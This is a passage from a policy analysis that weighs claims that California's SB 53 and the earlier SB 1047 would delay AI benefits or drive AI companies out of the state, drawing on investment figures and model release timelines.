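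The calculation depends most on two unknowns, the length of the delay and the reduction in risk. Opponents of state laws did not estimate the delay in their letters to Newsom, Congress and the White House. CCIA wrote in May 2025 that without preemption AI adoption "would likely slow massively", which is too vague to use in the calculation.

CCIA's November estimate implies a ten-year delay in AI's benefits. If state laws canceled AI's whole effect on growth until 2035, the economy would then be getting no more from AI than it did in 2025. Wagener did not defend a delay that long, and it would be an extraordinary result for laws that mostly concern deepfakes, disclosure and government purchasing.

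Supporters of safety laws have a similar problem, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how much a published safety plan reduces the chance of a catastrophe. A plan might reduce it substantially by exposing a careless developer, or not at all if developers only write down what they already do. But even a small reduction would justify a disclosure law, while a release ban that caused long delays would have to reduce the risk much more.

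### Have AI companies left California?

In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047 could be "another government decision that pushes tech companies out of California". The firm noted that California had ranked only ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs since 2022. The ranking and the job losses both came before the state had any frontier safety law. Companies also leave because of taxes, housing costs and other regulations, so a departure after SB 53 took effect in January 2026 would not by itself show that the law caused it.

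There is no sign so far that AI companies are leaving California in large numbers. EPIC points out that most of the country's AI companies are still there, but this is weak evidence about companies at the margin, such as a startup whose founders chose Texas from the beginning.

The investment figures are strong but less relevant. Bove reports that the largest technology companies had committed around $650 billion to AI infrastructure for 2026. That total is nationwide, and much of it pays for data centers, which companies often build far from their researchers. It is evidence that state laws have not deterred investment in American AI, but not that California has kept its share.

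Developers have also continued to release powerful models. Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, introduced Mythos in April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect. Carollo and colleagues found that models were improving steadily, and by some measures faster than before. Anthropic itself restricted Mythos at first, according to CSIS, and the federal government ordered the withdrawals in June, so California did not cause the best-known interruptions.

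Progress might have been faster still without SB 53. But a developer that left California would probably still have to follow the law if it kept serving customers there. New York and Illinois now have similar laws, so moving to another state is also less useful for avoiding such laws than it seemed in 2024.

This only partly tests the predictions about SB 1047, because SB 53 is much milder. It has no shutdown requirement and lacks the new developer liability that, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out, helped make SB 1047 controversial. A company might be willing to publish a safety plan but move, or keep a model private, to avoid being sued for a catastrophe.

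If companies had left California over SB 53, that would have been strong evidence that they would have left over SB 1047 too, but their staying is much weaker evidence that SB 1047 would have been harmless. It does count against the broader claim that any state safety law for frontier models would drive developers away. Illinois's audit requirement will be a somewhat harder test of that claim once it takes effect.
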